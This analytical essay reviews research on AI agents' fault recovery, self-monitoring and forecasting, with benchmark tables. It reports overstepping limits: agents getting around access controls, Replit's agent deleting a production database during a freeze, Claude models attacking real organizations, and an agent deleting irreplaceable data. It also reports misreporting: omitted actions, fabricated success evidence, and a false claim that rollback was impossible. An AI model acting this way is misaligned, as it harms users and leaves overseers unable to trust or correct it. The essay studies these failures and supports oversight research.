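Most of the agents in the row for denied permissions gave up honestly, but they could have finished, since each task had another route to the answer. Where data were missing or garbled, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs. Nothing prompted them to recover, so they did not try. Kaynar and colleagues then added a second, stronger model, together with code that checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in any tool's output. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident wrong ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

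The newest models do much better on standard errors. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected faults into a real installation of GitLab, a system for managing software projects. In its later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude completed every recoverable case for which there is a result. However, the tasks were narrow, the prompt supplied the exact text to file, and the scaffold handled some of the recovery automatically.

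### Changing the environment without telling the agent

A broken tool often returns an error code with a well-known remedy. Recovery is harder when everything works but something the plan relied on is no longer true. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) start from a run in which an agent solved a command-line task. They identify an assumption behind the solution and change the environment so that the assumption no longer holds. For example, if the solution saved its results in a directory, they make that directory read-only. They keep a changed task only if the old solution fails, a revised one works, and GPT-5.5 can solve the changed task at least once.

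Seven models had five attempts at each task, with and without the hidden change. The results here are for the largest of three task sets, which has 140 pairs of tasks.

| Model | Original task | Changed task | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
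| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

On the other two sets, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. Scores on the original tasks poorly predict the size of the drop. GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but twelve points lower on the changed ones. The size of the drop also depends on which changes were tested, because Singh and colleagues discarded those that left the old solution working. The results therefore measure how agents cope when a change breaks their plan, not how often that happens in real software.

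To find out where recovery breaks down, they told the agents in advance what had changed but not what to do about it. The share of the loss that this wins back is

ρ = (P(told) − P(changed)) / (P(original) − P(changed))

where each P is a success rate. It averaged 71.7%. So most of the difficulty lay in working out what had changed and revising the plan partway through, and the agents usually had the skill to do the task the other way.

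Noticing a change is not enough for an agent to recover from it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized that something was different in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. A judge built on GPT-5.5 assigned these stages, so GPT-5.5's own figures need some caution, but GPT-5.5 also succeeded more often. The weaker agents more often retried what had already failed.

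When a hidden change broke the plan, even the strongest agents missed the goal in about a quarter of attempts on the largest task set. This counts against GitHub Next's prediction that an agent will end up at its goal, although the strategies in its essay are real and a script could not have improvised them.

### METR's time horizon

The experiments so far break one thing in a fairly short task. Long tasks give a different kind of evidence, because over many hours of work some steps will fail without anyone arranging it, and an agent that finishes must have recovered from most of them. The research organization METR measures this indirectly. The 50% time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts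 each task about eight times, and METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write that curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above that are unreliable with its current tasks. METR described the figures it published in June for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Poleg's chart of METR's results, in *Old/New*, covers 26 models up to April 2026 and gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

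If the risk of an unrecovered failure were the same in every hour of work, a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task would correspond to a risk of about 4% per hour. That is impressive for unsupervised work, but the horizon doesn't measure how many errors the agent made or how it recovered from them. METR's tasks are also more controlled than the web shop. They are self-contained software tasks with automatic scoring, and their environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it. There is usually no colleague to consult and no customer whom a bad attempt could harm. An agent gets credit for completing the task, and its score depends little on whether its method was acceptable or whether it should have stopped.

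### Choosing a safe workaround, or stopping

A workaround can reach the goal and still be a bad response if it exceeds the agent's permissions, exposes private data or does something nobody can undo. Sometimes there is no acceptable way to reach the goal, and the agent should stop or ask someone who is allowed to decide.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) looked for unsafe workarounds in 2,000 runs with ordinary errors, such as a missing file, a web page that no longer exists or a denied permission. GPT-5 was the main model, and the other runs used different GPT models, Gemini, Grok or Claude. In 64.9% of the runs, the agent did at least one thing the researchers rated medium or high risk, ranging from searching unrelated files to getting around access controls. More reasoning effort didn't reduce this behavior, and the agents left about half of it out of their final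 reports. The same method flagged almost nothing in 406 successful runs without an error.

The rate is not an estimate for everyday work, because in several scenarios the thing the user wanted did not exist or was off limits, so an agent could "succeed" only by overreaching. Some of the flagged searches would also strike many users as mere diligence. The result still raises a problem for GitHub Next's essay, which recommends looking elsewhere for a missing resource as one of its strategies. One of the agents, blocked by a rate limit, kept widening its search until it found the website owner's contact details and sent an email nobody had asked for. The essay does say that agents should act within the boundaries people set, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to encounter cases where nobody has thought to set one.

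Agents can also give up too early. In Gupta's main comparison, some agents received a detailed message that listed the unfinished steps and ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. Others received a neutral reminder to continue. GPT-4o mini, an older model, completed 57.4% of tasks with the detailed message and 65.7% with the reminder. In all 20 cases where only the agent with the reminder succeeded, the service had imposed a pause of one or five seconds, and the agent with the detailed message gave up instead of waiting. Gupta can't tell which part of the message caused this. In another condition, he revoked the agent's permission halfway through, which made the task impossible. He notes that reporting the denial may then be appropriate, but his success score counts it as a failure, so operators can't use the score to judge whether an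 agent stops when it should.

The best-known case of an agent that should have waited involves Replit, which sells an AI coding service. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and SFist (2025) reported that the agent also had a standing instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent still deleted the live production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and called it "unacceptable".

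The agent's next response could have made the loss permanent. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database were gone. He tried the rollback and it worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, which differs slightly from his own account, but in both accounts the agent was wrong about recovery.

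Why the agent acted is much less clear. The widely repeated explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking" comes from the agent's answers when Lemkin questioned it afterwards, Tom's Hardware reported. This is weak evidence, because a model can fluently explain its behavior without a reliable record of the cause. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV.

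Judging the response doesn't require a theory of the cause. Waiting for Lemkin during the freeze would have taken a little time, while the deletion put months of work at risk. An agent in doubt should compare the delay with the potential damage, and give extra weight to whether it can undo the action. Masad's remedies included separate databases for development and production and a planning-only mode, which take the dangerous option away from the agent without improving its judgment.

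### Familiar and unfamiliar faults

Agents seem to recover best from faults that resemble those they met in training. Timeouts and rejected requests appear in many programming discussions, usually next to their solutions. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) removes this help by hiding the meaning of the tools' names, so agents must try each tool to learn what it does. It also changes what the tools do during the session. Agents tended to search exhaustively even when what they had already learned about the tools indicated the next step. In examples from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model trained on sample conversations kept calling old tools after the researchers had replaced them, while a model trained by trial and error sometimes switched to the new ones.

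Singh and colleagues tested whether training helps a small model, Qwen3-8B, handle changed tasks. After training on ordinary tasks, it solved 11.1% of new changed tasks from the same source. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions, it solved between 27.6% and 29.5%. On a different benchmark, the same training raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0% at best. Training with disruptions helped, but most of the gain was on tasks similar to those used in training.

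These patterns may have explanations other than familiarity. The faults that agents handle well also tend to be easy to notice and simple to fix, and outside researchers can rarely check what was in a commercial model's training data. Zhu and colleagues found that agents did much worse when an error persisted than when it occurred once, although both kinds came with a clear message. This suggests that finding a new route is itself difficult. The hidden changes in Singh's study were also not very strange, since GPT-5.5 devised them and had to be able to solve them. The evidence supports relying on current agents to recover from obvious, common errors that have a standard remedy. Agents do worse on faults that are both hard to notice and new, and there are far fewer results on such faults.

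## Monitoring: whether an agent can tell that its picture of the world is wrong

An agent can only respond to faults it has noticed, and agents tend to do worst with faults that produce no error message. An agent monitors its environment by reading logs, metrics and the output of its tools. It monitors itself by checking whether it has made a mistake, how much context, time and money it has left, and whether the task is still the one it assumed.

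The web shop's agent may be good at noticing reported errors but bad at noticing that its own assumptions are wrong. If three tests fail, the failures appear as text in the context window, and language models are good at interpreting text. But suppose the agent assumes it is working on a test copy of the database when it is connected to the live one. Every command succeeds and the results look normal. To catch the mistake, the agent would have to question its assumption and check it, even though nothing in the context window suggests a problem. This can be harder because the model's earlier statements are in the same window as the tool output, so by step 30 it can mistake a guess it made at step 3 for a fact.

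### Literal-minded machines and the Boeing 737 MAX

In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. An action that would be right if the model were accurate may be disastrous in the real world. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) applies this warning to AI agents and extends it to people. The machine's model can become outdated as the world changes, and people's understanding of the machine can also become wrong. The web shop's engineer may therefore be wrong about what the agent is doing even when the agent is right about the database.

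Woods and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker consider automation dangerous when it is "wrong, strong and silent". It is strong if it has the authority to act by itself, and silent if the people responsible for it can't easily see what it is doing or is about to do. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX.

Boeing gave this aircraft new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, it indicated that the aircraft was pitching up when it was flying normally. MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, paused for 5, and repeated this for as long as the false reading lasted. By design, its commands were about twice as strong as the pilots' own. The crew of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in 2018, had never heard of MCAS, because the manuals and training didn't mention it.

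After that accident, pilots received a procedure for switching off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail, and adjusting the tail by hand. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in 2019, the dive was so fast that the crew could not turn the hand wheel against the force of the air. The only option left was to switch the motor back on, which also reactivated MCAS. The two accidents killed 346 people.

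Comparing the sensor with a second one would have exposed the false reading. The aircraft had an alert for such disagreements, but it didn't work on about 80% of the fleet. Dekker and Woods count the sensors, the alerts and the crew's controls as part of the automation, so they reject the argument some people made that the automation had not failed because the software did what its designers intended. Similarly, an agent's model can reason correctly from a false line in its instructions, and an investigator who examines only the model will find nothing wrong with it.

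The comparison with MCAS is limited, however, because MCAS had one input and no way to look for another. An agent built on a language model can run a second command, compare two sources or ask somebody, so its design does not force it to be literal-minded. Experiments are needed to find out whether it uses these abilities.

### Observability and redirectability

Observability is how easily the people supervising automation can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Redirectability is how easily they can change its course or stop it. MCAS had poor observability and poor redirectability.

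When an engineer asks an agent to explain what it is doing, the answer comes from the same model, working from the same record. If the agent has mistaken the live database for the test copy, it will explain clearly that it is updating the test copy. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and found that 26% of them included fabricated evidence of success. Woods cites a study in which explanations from an AI did not improve the joint performance of people and AI.

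Observability therefore requires a way for the engineer to check the agent's explanation, however fluent, against information the agent did not write. The scaffold could read the name of the connected database from the connection itself and display it next to the agent's statement of which database it is using. It could also show the next irreversible action before the agent takes it.

Redirecting an agent also takes more than typing "stop". The scaffold has to deliver the message between steps, and any later summary of the record has to keep it. The agent has to give up the belief behind its plan, or it may pursue the same mistake in another way. The operator also needs a way to halt the agent that does not depend on the model following instructions.

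Halting the agent can create another problem, as the second 737 MAX crew discovered. If the engineer cuts off the agent's access to the database and has no access herself, she stops the damage but can't repair it. Woods's slides summarize a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which found that difficulties in managing automation can lead to "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". An engineer who takes over a half-converted database during the evening rush would face a similar transfer.

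### Whether agents notice their own mistakes

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analyzed biological data. Human annotators marked the first step at which each run went wrong. Language models then checked the agent's later reasoning for any sign that it had noticed. Among runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it in 38.5% and went on to solve the task in only 30.5%. When agents did acknowledge a mistake, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

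| | Software repair | Terminal work |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task after a mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

In software repair, the agents' reasoning did not identify the mistake in 76% of cases, but they usually completed the task anyway. In terminal work, they usually noticed that something was wrong but rarely fixed it. Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback, because in software a failing test exposes an error and a passing test confirms the repair. The tasks also differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the whole explanation. If it is the main one, a coding agent that seems to monitor itself well is largely relying on its tests, and operators should expect it to miss more errors in work without them.

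False assumptions are especially hard to catch because they can go many steps without producing a visible sign. Zhao and colleagues examined failed runs from seven 2025 models. Half of the agents had made the decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's directory. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong place and saw its first error message 21 steps after the mistake. One short command would have shown which directory it was in.

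Even when error signals appear, agents often fail to use them. Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. The signals in successful runs may also have been easier to interpret, so the agents' attention may not explain the whole difference.

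*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering questions, for evidence that agents had received and ignored. In 68 of these runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. For example, one agent whose job was to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported them as verified. When an agent or tool flagged a problem, agents usually made a new plan that kept the old belief, so the problem recurred in a different form.

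These figures are weak evidence of how often agents overlook contradictory evidence in general, because Wang and colleagues selected only runs that had failed. A language model also did the annotation, and nobody checked how well it agreed with human annotators. Still, some of the cases are hard to explain except as an agent overlooking such evidence. In one published log they discuss, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

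There is also evidence that agents correct themselves quite often. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Without outside help, agents resolved 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Newer models may be better at this. On desktop tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.8% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4%.

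These results look better than Rahman's partly because Duan and colleagues used an easier measure. They counted an error as resolved once the local problem was gone, even if the agent later failed the task. The agent also didn't necessarily notice the errors it resolved. In 172 of the 725 resolved cases, it showed no sign of recognizing the error, and the problem disappeared as the work went on. When the agent visibly recognized an error, it usually did so within about one step, but this timing excludes errors that it never noticed or never resolved.

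A second model also struggles to find an agent's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues gave the complete records to six leading models, and even the best identified the first mistake in only 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the terminal runs. The task is harder still while a run is in progress. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model read unfinished runs and judge whether they could still succeed. It recognized 18.2% of the runs that could not when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also knew the requirements. Part of the difficulty, then, is that a failing run can look healthy to anyone who doesn't know exactly what it should achieve.

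Training a model specifically to find mistakes seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to do this and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. This raised success on terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. But the method only works if the agent can finish several attempts, and the web shop has only one live database.

### Contradictions, missing information and when to ask

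An agent may also receive contradictory information. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests this with tool results that contradict the user or one another, where the right response is to report the conflict and wait for guidance. *KC-Bench* (2026) includes a customer whose email address matches the record but whose name doesn't, and the agent should resolve the mismatch before it opens private data or changes anything. Both tests are useful because they count it as a failure when an agent continues as if nothing were wrong.

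*Arbiter* (2026) suggests why agents might do badly on such tests. If the instructions contain one rule to always use a certain tool and another never to use it, the model picks one and continues working. The paper argues that this skill at working around contradictions also keeps the model from recognizing them, so a separate observer has to detect them. The paper does not measure this effect, and the claim is probably too strong, since a model can be told to look for contradictions before it starts. But it fits the 19 runs in which Wang's agents mentioned the contradicting evidence and then ignored it.

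When information is missing, the agent can ask for it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents with simulated users, some of whom leave requirements unsaid. Most of these omissions occurred in tasks that involved finding information, yet only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of such cases. Of the 609 questions agents asked across all models and tasks, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

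Some of the questions about stated requirements were useful, because the user had asked to review the agent's actions first and the agent was mostly confirming them. How often agents asked depended heavily on their instructions. In tasks that required an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review first and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. An agent that asks because the user told it to may not have noticed that anything is missing.

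*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise success by an average of 15.3 percentage points, but it estimates little improvement in how often agents violate constraints. A plausible reason is that an agent can notice that a goal is vague but has no reason to ask about a rule it has never heard of, such as a ban on Friday releases. How often agents asked also varied considerably between scaffolds, so operators can influence this without changing the model.

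HiL-Bench, a benchmark described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), penalizes needless questions as well as failures to ask for help, because a test that rewarded every question would favor an agent that asks constantly.

### Keeping track of context and money

An agent has no direct measure of how much of its context window or budget is left unless the scaffold provides one. Few experiments seem to have tested how well agents track these resources. Wang and colleagues found that an exhausted budget contributed to 18 of their 95 failed runs, but this doesn't show whether the agents anticipated running out.

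Agents can also react badly to a shortage they have noticed. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, many of them late in long runs, when agents were trying to free up space. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, destroying the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. It then completed its task, and the test scored the run as a success.

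Tracking the remaining budget is probably the easiest part of self-monitoring to fix, because the scaffold can count tokens and dollars exactly and show the agent what is left at every step. The agent would still have to estimate how much the rest of the job will need.

### Three real organizations mistaken for an exercise

In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed what may be a case of literal-mindedness. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the systems of real organizations, three in all. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a security exercise. Their instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic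 and the company that provided the environment.

According to Anthropic, the models initially believed the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. This was understandable, since such exercises often include realistic details. The false instruction played much the same role as the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX, and an attack that would have been harmless in an exercise did harm because the systems were real. The three models involved reacted differently as signs accumulated that their targets were real.

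Claude Mythos 5 comes closest to Wiener's description. Early in its run, it reasoned that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the network were the real internet. It then rejected this possibility, which was correct, on weak evidence. It did not recognize the authorities that vouched for the network's security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. It never reconsidered, and it interpreted later activity by outside systems as part of the staging.

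Claude Opus 4.7 fits the description less well. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the target was real, but continued the attack. In its analysis, Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real system was part of the challenge. But in its more detailed account, the company attributes that reasoning to only two of the four runs. In the other two, a wrong picture of the world doesn't obviously explain why the model continued, and better monitoring alone might not have stopped it.

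The third model, an internal research version, treated its targets as simulated for most of its run. It then recognized that the system it had entered was unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped. Anthropic says that even this model went further than it should have. This model was the newest of the three, so its stopping might indicate progress, but Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The company also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That reading favors its own product, and no outside body had reviewed the evidence at the time of the disclosure.

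The case also bears on observability, because the models had written their doubts in plain English but nobody acted on them at the time. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organizations it had reached by then had not detected the intrusions themselves. A monitor that paused a run whenever the agent wrote that its target might be real could have interrupted all three models, though it would also have stopped some harmless exercises.

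## Anticipating: whether agents foresee trouble and prepare for it

Monitoring comes too late for damage that nobody can undo, so somebody has to anticipate it. An agent could do this in three ways. It could forecast external events, such as whether the web shop's database supplier will withdraw a feature. It could forecast its own success, such as whether it will complete a release. Or it could act on a forecast, for example by making a backup, trying the release on a copy, or warning the engineer that it may need her. Forecasts build readiness only if they change the agent's behavior, so an agent that predicts a 30% chance of failure but works as it would at 1% is no better prepared.

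The change has to come early. Woods's fire commander asks for more crews too late, and much of her problem is travel time. If extra crews take ten minutes to arrive, she has to compare the crews she has with the fire as it will be in ten minutes. If she waits until everyone is busy, the fire spreads for ten minutes while she has no spare crew to send. Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, call this kind of failure decompensation, in which the system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade.

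If a commander calls for crews early, some will arrive and find nothing to do. A commander whose requests were all needed is probably calling too late. Similarly, if the web shop's engineer needs 20 minutes to reach a computer, the agent has to call her before it knows whether its own repair will work.

### Forecasting events in the world

AI systems are now about as good as skilled people at forecasting public events. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Entrants in this seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus predict such things as the price of Brent crude and whether an American state will restrict data centers. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand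 dollars, and it beat the systems of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The human entrants were not necessarily the best available, so a comparison with professionals is more informative. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten Metaculus professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, which is well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

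*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with a company that builds forecasting bots, attributes the gain to speed. A bot can do a week of a human forecaster's research in half an hour, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. But the essay calls the recent tournament wins "exhibition results".

Success in these contests doesn't show that an agent can foresee trouble in its own work. Tournament organizers write the questions, but the web shop's agent would have to come up with its own. That is most of the difficulty, because once somebody asks what happens if the release stops halfway, the answer is fairly obvious. The bots also rely on news and public records, whereas the history of the shop's payment service exists only in its own logs, if anywhere. And Metaculus scores how close a probability came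 to the outcome, not whether anyone prepared for it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* itself suggests that working out how to use forecasts may be harder than making them accurate.

### Forecasting one's own success

Researchers judge an agent's forecasts of its own success by calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. An agent discriminates well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it will solve than to those it will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An agent that succeeds at 60% of tasks and predicts 60% for every one is perfectly calibrated on average but does not discriminate between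 tasks.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this ranking, except within the Claude family.

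The overestimates can be very large on harder work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 demanding software changes. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. The table shows the average estimates.

| Model | Actual success | Quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Finished work |
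|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the work, but by about as much in the runs that succeeded as in those that failed, so an operator could not have used the drop to identify the failing runs. Claude's average estimate fell below its true success rate, then rose to 61% when the estimating agent reviewed the finished code.

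Seeing the finished code didn't improve discrimination either. AUROC fell from 0.62 before the work began to 0.58 afterwards for GPT, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, though with only 100 tasks these drops could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the first estimate of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The estimate made after reading the neat finished code was 82%, but the code failed.

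Barkan and colleagues had earlier found a different pattern when they asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour's prompt told the estimating agent to look for signs of confusion, which may explain some of the contrast. In Barkan's study, only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting an answer than at the first step, so predictions do not reliably improve as a task proceeds.

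Estimates also depend on how researchers ask for them. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to search for bugs first, the share of failed solutions that still received a high estimate fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT, however, the estimates for good and bad solutions fell equally. A fixed numerical correction would have improved its calibration more, and neither method helps an operator decide which work to distrust.

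Training can help an agent predict, before it starts work, which tasks it will fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the untrained agent, when set to produce its most likely answer, gave an estimate of exactly 0.50 at the first step of each of 64 tasks. Across all tasks, training raised the AUROC at that step from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The trained agents had learned which tasks were hard for them, but they still could not tell a good first action from a bad one on the same task.

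External monitors have run into the same limit. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. After 20,000 tokens, when most agents had run a test, the study's predictors ranked the attempts no better than chance. These predictors were simple statistical models and one small language model, so a stronger monitor might do better. For now, early predictions seem more useful for deciding which jobs to give an agent than for deciding whether to abandon an attempt. In 216 of the 224 configurations they compared, letting the agent continue solved more tasks, at lower cost, than stopping some runs and restarting.

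### When a safeguard is worth buying

A forecast has practical value if it leads to a better decision. Suppose a release has a 20% chance of failing and a failure would cost the web shop 100 units. A safeguard, say a full rehearsal on a copy of the database, costs 5 units and halves the risk. The expected costs are:

| | True risk: 20% | Believed risk: 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rehearsal | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 |
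| With the rehearsal | 5 + 0.10 × 100 = 15 | 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 6 |

The rehearsal saves 5 units on average. An agent that believes the risk is 2% will skip it, and by its own figures it is right to do so. In general, a safeguard that costs c and removes a share r of the risk is worth buying when

p > c / (r × L)

where p is the probability of failure and L is the loss. Here the threshold is 5 / (0.5 × 100), or 10%.

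Overconfidence therefore causes harm only when it moves the estimated risk of failure below the threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, which implies a 27% risk of failure. The true figure was 65%, but even a 27% risk is high enough to justify the rehearsal. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of success before starting work averaged 99%. An agent acting on a 1% risk would skip the rehearsal every time, although Gemini failed at 78% of the tasks.

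An operator can also apply the safeguard without a forecast from the agent. Suppose half the releases carry a 5% risk and the other half 35%, so the average is still 20%. Never rehearsing costs an average of 20 units per release, and rehearsing every release costs 15. An agent that could perfectly tell the two kinds apart would rehearse only the risky ones, lowering the average to 13.75. Rehearsing every release therefore saves 5 of the 6.25 units that such an agent would save. Telling the two kinds apart well becomes more valuable when safeguards are burdensome, for example when each one takes an hour of the engineer's evening.

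### What agents do with their forecasts

Barkan and colleagues tested such decisions directly. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete about half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could complete. GPT-4.1 was also shown its failures but hardly changed its behavior, and it roughly broke even.

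Other experiments, on answering questions, have produced conflicting results about whether confidence guides behavior. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could express uncertainty but did not decline to answer more often when the prompt raised the penalty for a wrong answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that an internal sense of confidence influences whether models answer or abstain. These findings can both be true if a model withholds answers it doubts but gives little weight to the consequences of a mistake. Such an agent would respond to p in the safeguard calculation and ignore L, so it would take no more care with the live database than with a test copy.

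A less reliable example comes from Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for auditing agents. It ran 56 betting agents during the football World Cup and reported that 24% of their bets went against the outcome their own reasoning most supported. That can be sensible, since an unlikely outcome is worth backing at long enough odds. The company also claimed, more tellingly, that 68% of the agents would have made more money by sizing their bets to match their own probabilities.

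Making an agent write down a forecast doesn't ensure that the forecast has any effect. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents worked on improving algorithms, and the scaffold required them to predict a range for each score in advance. Depending on the setup, 32% to 61% of scores fell inside the predicted range, and the predictions never improved during a run. Agents without the prediction step did just as well.

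Agents can also see that a task is impossible and still fail to decline it properly. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave an agent running GPT-5.5 a procedure for abandoning tasks and tested it on 64 tasks that it should abandon, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 cases (84.4%), but it also avoided inventing a result, abandoned the task itself and gave the correct reason in only 26 (40.6%).

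Chen and colleagues separated the agent's own behavior from the scaffold's. In one version, the scaffold inspected the environment and wrote the notice of abandonment. By a simple count, this version gave 53 correct responses out of 64, but the agent had written none of them. They also searched automatically for scaffolds that made the agent itself respond better, which raised its strict score from 45.3% to 93.8% on the tasks used in the search. On new customer-service tasks, however, a scaffold selected only for declining impossible requests did not improve results on those requests, and success on possible ones fell from 59.4% to 28.1%.

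Agents are similarly weak at calling for help early. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives coding agents incomplete specifications and lets them decide whether to ask. No leading model regained more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its results, including on a different kind of task, so this weakness may not last.

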